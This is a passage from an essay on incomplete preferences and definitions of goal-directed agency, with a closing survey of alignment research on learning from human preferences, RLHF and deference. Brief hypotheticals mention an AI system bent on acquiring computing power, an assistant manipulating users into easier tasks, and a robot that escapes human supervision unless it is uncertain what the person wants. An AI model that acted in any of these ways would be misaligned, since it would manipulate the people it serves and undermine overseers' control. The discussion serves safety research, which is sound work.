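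If the tester asked each question only once and her answers happened to form the cycle, her score would be zero, the same as for someone who chooses at random. Graded measures therefore mishandle gaps in preferences, but the problem affects them less because most people's gaps change the total little over a wide range of choices.

### Whether people only approximate ideal agents

A defender of D can say that complete preferences are an ideal and that people count as goal-directed because they come close to it. Physicists describe frictionless surfaces without denying that real surfaces have friction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that utility functions at best approximate people's preferences.

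This is a good defence of using utility functions to predict people, but accepting it means giving up D. If coming close to the ideal is enough, a person is goal-directed because a utility function fits her well, which is the criterion in the graded definitions.

Gaps also differ from the errors that such idealisations usually ignore. In a standard model of imperfect choice, a person has a complete ranking and chooses the better option more reliably as $\beta$ rises. Taking more care would bring her choices closer to that ranking. The woman choosing between law and music has no underlying ranking of the two, so taking more care would not bring her choices closer to one.

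More intelligence might not bring an agent closer to the ideal either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no computation practical for an agent with limited time produces choices that satisfy the axioms of rationality.

The defender would do better to weaken the axiom. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists require only that preferences be "coherently extendible", which means that someone could fill in the gaps without contradicting the agent's existing preferences. The woman meets this condition because any single weighting between 0.3 and 0.7 would complete her preferences, whereas a person with circular preferences does not meet it. A definition that required only this would still exclude people whose preferences conflict, but not those who merely lack some.

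### Whether full reflection would close the gaps

Another defence applies D to the preferences people would have after full reflection. The experiments give it limited support, since practice made people's choices between gambles more consistent but they still deferred about as often as before. In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that the options in such choices are on a par. If so, the woman could reflect indefinitely and correctly conclude that neither career is better.

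There may also be no fact about what she would prefer after reflection. She might come to favour law if she thought about money first, and music if she began by remembering a concert. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The weighing may leave some options unranked. They still accept a form of idealisation, suggesting that people's preferences be linked to how those people would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed, but they don't assume that such people could rank everything.

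Even if unlimited reflection would complete the woman's preferences, she is acting on the ones she has now. They explain why she is practising the clarinet, applying to law firms and saving for tuition. A definition based on her ideal preferences might classify her correctly, but for a reason unconnected with her behaviour, and nobody could check it.

### When a definition may reject a paradigm

The last defence is to reject premise 1. Scientists sometimes overrule what seemed to be clear cases, as biologists rightly did when they stopped classifying whales as fish. Similarly, perhaps ordinary adults are not goal-directed agents, or are so only part of the time. Kenton and colleagues say that people can be "almost perfectly agentic" in one setting and as easy to manipulate as tools in another.

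A definition may exclude a paradigm case if doing so explains more than including it would. Classifying whales as mammals helps explain why they breathe air and suckle their young, and the old mistake of calling them fish is easy to understand because they live in the sea and have fins. Excluding people with gaps in their preferences offers no comparable benefit. If the woman's last gap closed, D would imply that she had become goal-directed, although almost nothing she did would change.

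The purpose of the definition also matters. Kenton and colleagues want to identify agents because AI systems that competently pursue goals might be dangerous. Suppose that an AI system is determined to acquire computing power but has a gap between two colours of paint. The gap doesn't make the system any safer, but the system would no longer count as goal-directed under D.

Much larger gaps could make a system safer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, consider an AI assistant that has complete preferences within each context it works in but no preferences between different sequences of contexts. It would perform each task effectively without manipulating its users into giving it easier ones. This proposal only makes sense if a system with gaps can still pursue goals, so completeness marks an important difference between two kinds of goal-directed system.

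### What alignment researchers conclude

Alignment researchers have mostly used incomplete preferences to ask a different question, which is what an AI system should learn from people who have them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most of them do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. If people's preferences are incomplete, then for some choices there will be no preference to use as that substitute.

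Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. Those experiments support the claim for some gambles on a single occasion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own example is a weightier choice, between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They conclude that learning a single reward function from someone's choices is suitable only for narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. For other purposes, a system could keep a separate score for each value or give each option a range of utilities. They also warn against AI systems that steer people into particular careers because designers programmed the systems to treat those careers as best.

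Their larger conclusion is that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as the norms for a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. Incompleteness alone doesn't establish this, but they have other reasons, including that preferences change over time. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) agrees that preference data cannot reveal people's values when they have no preference, but objects that norms can be incommensurable too. An assistant might have to choose between being frank and being kind when its role doesn't settle which to choose. If so, a designer who replaces preferences with norms still faces the same problem.

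*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the more modest recommendation that, before combining people's judgments in RLHF, researchers find out which ones express stable preferences and which ones people give "in the absence of any underlying preference". The methods for detecting gaps in preferences could help. For example, a researcher could correct a small mistake in one of two model responses and see whether people then choose it.

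Treating gaps in a person's preferences as mistakes could also affect whether a machine accepts human control. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a robot that can act immediately, do nothing or defer to a human. If the human is fully rational, the robot is always willing to defer. If she makes mistakes, the robot will remain under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants. A rational person forced to choose between incomparable options can appear to make mistakes, so the paper proposes dropping the assumption that her preferences are complete.

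*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he is right, any utility function must weigh these values arbitrarily, violate transitivity by switching between rankings, or leave some of them out. This is a serious objection to using one utility function, but a weaker one to using a set of them, because the unanimity model leaves conflicts between values unresolved without violating transitivity. *The Specification Trap* considers a similar approach and objects that no weighting resolves every conflict without sacrificing something that matters. But people face the same sacrifices, so this objection doesn't show that the model misrepresents them.

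Chang has applied the idea of parity to the design of AI systems. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang described "two fundamental mistakes about human values" in AI design. Chang wants machines to recognise when options are on a par and to leave those choices to a person. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, a UK government grant for AI safety research supports the project. A machine that learned only from forced choices would have trouble recognising parity, because its data would not distinguish a person who regards two options as on a par from one who is indifferent or has changed her mind.
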